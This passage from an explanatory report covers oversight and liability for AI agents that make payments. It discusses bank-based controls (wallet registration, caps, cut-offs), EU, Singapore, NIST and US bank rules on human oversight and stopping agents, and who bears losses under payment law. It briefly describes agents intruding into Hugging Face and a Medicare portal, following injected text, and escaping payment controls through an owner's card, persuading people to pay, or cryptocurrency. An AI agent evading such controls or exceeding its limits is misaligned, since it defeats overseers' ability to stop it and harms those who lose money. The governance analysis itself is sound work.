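Someone also has to certify the agent's identity. South and colleagues suggest that vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could act as identity providers or work with one. This would be convenient for users, but the vendor would then be certifying the identity of an agent it sells. South and colleagues also warn that a central provider could track an agent's activity across many services. For the invoice agent, using the company's own identity provider avoids both problems.

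### Control through the payment system

Banks and card networks could control agents even when their vendors don't. Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, made this case in September 2025 on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff publish their own views. Payments are easy to count and pass through a small number of firms, which already have to block money laundering and breaches of sanctions. Authorities could use the same firms to:

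- register every wallet, or payment account, that an agent controls
- cap its payments or restrict their purpose
- manage agents' software connections to financial services more closely
- flag unusual payments and refer them to someone
- cut agents off in high-risk situations, under powers prepared in advance

People would keep their current freedom to spend, and governments could relax the rules for agents if the fears proved exaggerated. Denton leaves open whether central banks, consumer regulators or a new authority should be in charge.

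The proposal suits the invoice agent well, because a bank could cap the registered wallet as a whole without depending on the vendor's software.

The intrusions at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal in mid-2026 didn't depend on the agents making a payment, although Denton argues that AI systems without financial access can't act at a meaningful scale in today's economy. OpenAI was supplying the computing power. A regulator could hardly have stopped the agents by freezing OpenAI's bank accounts, because the servers could have kept running for some time, and the freeze would have affected the whole company.

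An agent can also spend money without a registered wallet. If it uses its owner's card, the payment looks like the owner's, so registration depends on the separate identities that agents now lack. It could also persuade a person to pay, or use cryptocurrency. Denton argues that most useful purchases still require ordinary money, so authorities can watch the exchanges where people convert cryptocurrency. Even decentralised networks tend to develop large intermediaries. This argument is reasonable for an agent that hires people or rents servers, but weaker for two agents that trade data for cryptocurrency and never convert it.

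Denton accepts that enforcement would be imperfect and aims only to make undesirable behaviour harder. By that standard the proposal looks useful against financial harm, though it can't serve as a general off-switch. Payment firms also have a conflict of interest, because they earn fees on transactions, and Visa, Mastercard and PayPal have announced plans to let agents make payments. Cutting off an agent by mistake would be serious, so a company whose agent loses access would need a quick appeal and another way to pay its suppliers.

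### Official rules in late 2026

Few official texts tell an organisation which permission design to use for an agent. The table compares four of them, of which only the EU's is binding law.

| Design | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Singapore's framework | NIST guidance | Revised US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance approval | Required | Recommended | Recommended | Left open |
| Rules and limits | Left open | Recommended | Recommended | Left open |
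| Expiring permissions | Left open | Permitted | Recommended | Left open |
| Review of each action | Required only for remote biometric identification | Recommended for high-stakes steps | Recommended as the stakes rise | Left open |
| Monitoring with a stop | Required | Recommended | Recommended | Left open |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Where appropriate, they must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. The system must also help them stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much.

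Human oversight under Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action, except in remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. In that case, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 also sets no time limit for a stop to take effect, which is a serious omission for fast agents.

The EU AI Act requires an assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and safety components of electricity supply, and providers carry out the assessment themselves for most of them. An agent that helps keep a power grid safe could therefore fall under Article 14, which requires human oversight, but one that pays invoices probably wouldn't.

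These duties aren't yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Singapore's government published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Organisations that follow it should limit what an agent can reach, test it before deployment, and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. According to *Agent Risk Management*, a blog post written with the help of an AI model, the framework assesses agents by how much they decide for themselves and what they can do in the world. The framework also recommends a gradual rollout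 with continuous monitoring, since nobody can foresee every risk. This is close to the combination of designs that Surapani and colleagues propose, but each organisation has to choose its own limits.

In the United States, NIST has produced principles for agent identity but no finished guide. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* says NIST's February concept paper proposed a demonstration in enterprise settings. The paper drew more than 600 responses, and NIST then published ten design tenets on 27 October. The tenets also cover consumers' agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. They call for a separate identity for each agent, minimal access that is temporary and revocable, a record that the agent can't alter, and human involvement as the stakes rise.

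NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every tenet. In a November copy of the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project was still collecting comments. (US federal agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI.)

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA also published voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they include least privilege, ways to end an agent's activity quickly, and a risk assessment that satisfies the organisation's leaders before work starts. The agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's limits or safeguards. If an agent follows injected text, its action falls outside this definition because the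 attacker counts as having instructed it. The invoice company would still need to prepare for that case, because it would lose the money either way.

US banks have less guidance on AI agents. *Agent Risk Management* reports that three federal bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk in April 2026 and excluded generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. If so, the guidance neither requires nor rules out any of the permission designs. Banks still have a general duty to manage risk, so a bank that uses an agent has to choose its own tests and limits and be ready to defend them to an examiner.

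### Who pays for a wrong payment

An AI agent isn't a legal person and can't pay damages, so the loss falls on a person or a company. South and colleagues discuss the case of Air Canada, which argued that it wasn't liable for wrong information from its chatbot. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The case concerned advice to a customer and doesn't settle how several companies should share a loss.

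Payment law has more detailed answers, though most of them predate AI agents. In the United States, the main law on business transfers is Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. The bank and its customer agree on a security procedure, such as a token or a code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss even if nobody authorised the payment. The customer can avoid the loss by proving that the breach didn't come through its own staff or systems, which would be difficult if its own AI agent sent the payment.

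Suppose a company's clerk approves a $1,000 payment to a fraudster's account. The company authorised the payment, so the bank owes it nothing, and the company has to try to recover the money from the recipient. The company, rather than the clerk, normally bears the loss from such an honest mistake. The approval is good evidence that the company agreed to the payment, even if the clerk looked at it for only two seconds. NIST warns that reflexive approvals undermine the accountability they are supposed to provide.

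UK law gives more protection to some people who approve a fraudulent payment. Since October 2024, banks have generally had to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and charities up to £85,000 when a fraudster tricks them into making a domestic transfer. The rules are written for cases where the fraudster deceived the customer, and it seems unsettled whether a customer could claim if the fraudster deceived only the customer's agent.

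**A rule allowed it.** If the agent pays an inflated $900 invoice under a standing rule, the company authorised that payment too. If a fault makes the agent pay $8,000 when the company's own limit is $5,000, a bank that did not know about the limit can probably still charge the company, because the payment came with the right credential.

The result may change if the company and the bank have agreed on the limit in writing, because under Article 4A the bank is expected to comply with such restrictions. The runaway fault sends $3 million in five minutes. If the bank had agreed to a cap of $100,000 per 15 minutes and ignored it, the company would have a good argument that the bank should bear the $2.9 million above the cap. The company would not have that argument if the cap existed only in the agent's software.

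US consumers have stronger protection under a federal rule called Regulation E, but it has a gap when they share access to their accounts. If a thief uses a stolen card, the consumer's loss is at most $50, provided she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft. But if she gives her card or login to someone who then spends more than she allowed, she is fully liable until she tells the bank that this person no longer has her permission. The official commentary gives relatives and colleagues as examples. By analogy, a consumer who shares her banking login with an AI agent might be liable for everything it spends beyond what she allowed. A court could also treat the agent as her own tool, which would leave her liable in much the same way.

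**If a monitor missed the payment**, who bears the loss depends on whose monitor it was. A failure in the company's own rate counter doesn't change its position towards the bank. But suppose the company and the bank have agreed on a procedure to detect duplicates, and the agent sends one payment twice after a timeout. Under Article 4A, the bank bears the loss if the company followed its part of the procedure and the bank would have caught the duplicate by running its own check.

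UK and EU law applies a similar idea to identity checks. If the payer's bank doesn't require strong customer authentication, the payer doesn't bear the loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. A bank that wants to make payment easier therefore has a reason to skip the check only when the risk is low.

People who are harmed by an agent but have no contract with its operator would usually have to show that the operator was careless. Monitoring records can help either side, since they may show that the operator stopped the agent promptly, which suggests reasonable care, or that staff dismissed an alert and so missed a chance to prevent the harm. The risk of creating damaging evidence could tempt companies to keep fewer records, unless the law requires logs or courts treat missing ones as a sign of carelessness.

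The vendor's share depends largely on its contract. Business software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to about what the customer paid over the previous year. If the invoice company pays $60,000 a year for its agent and loses $3 million because the vendor's reviewer failed, such a clause would leave it with at least $2.94 million of the loss. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, wouldn't help the company because it compensates individuals for injury and damage to private property or data, but not businesses for lost money. The company could negotiate a higher limit for losses from payments that the vendor's reviewer approved, which would give the vendor a financial reason to make that reviewer stricter.
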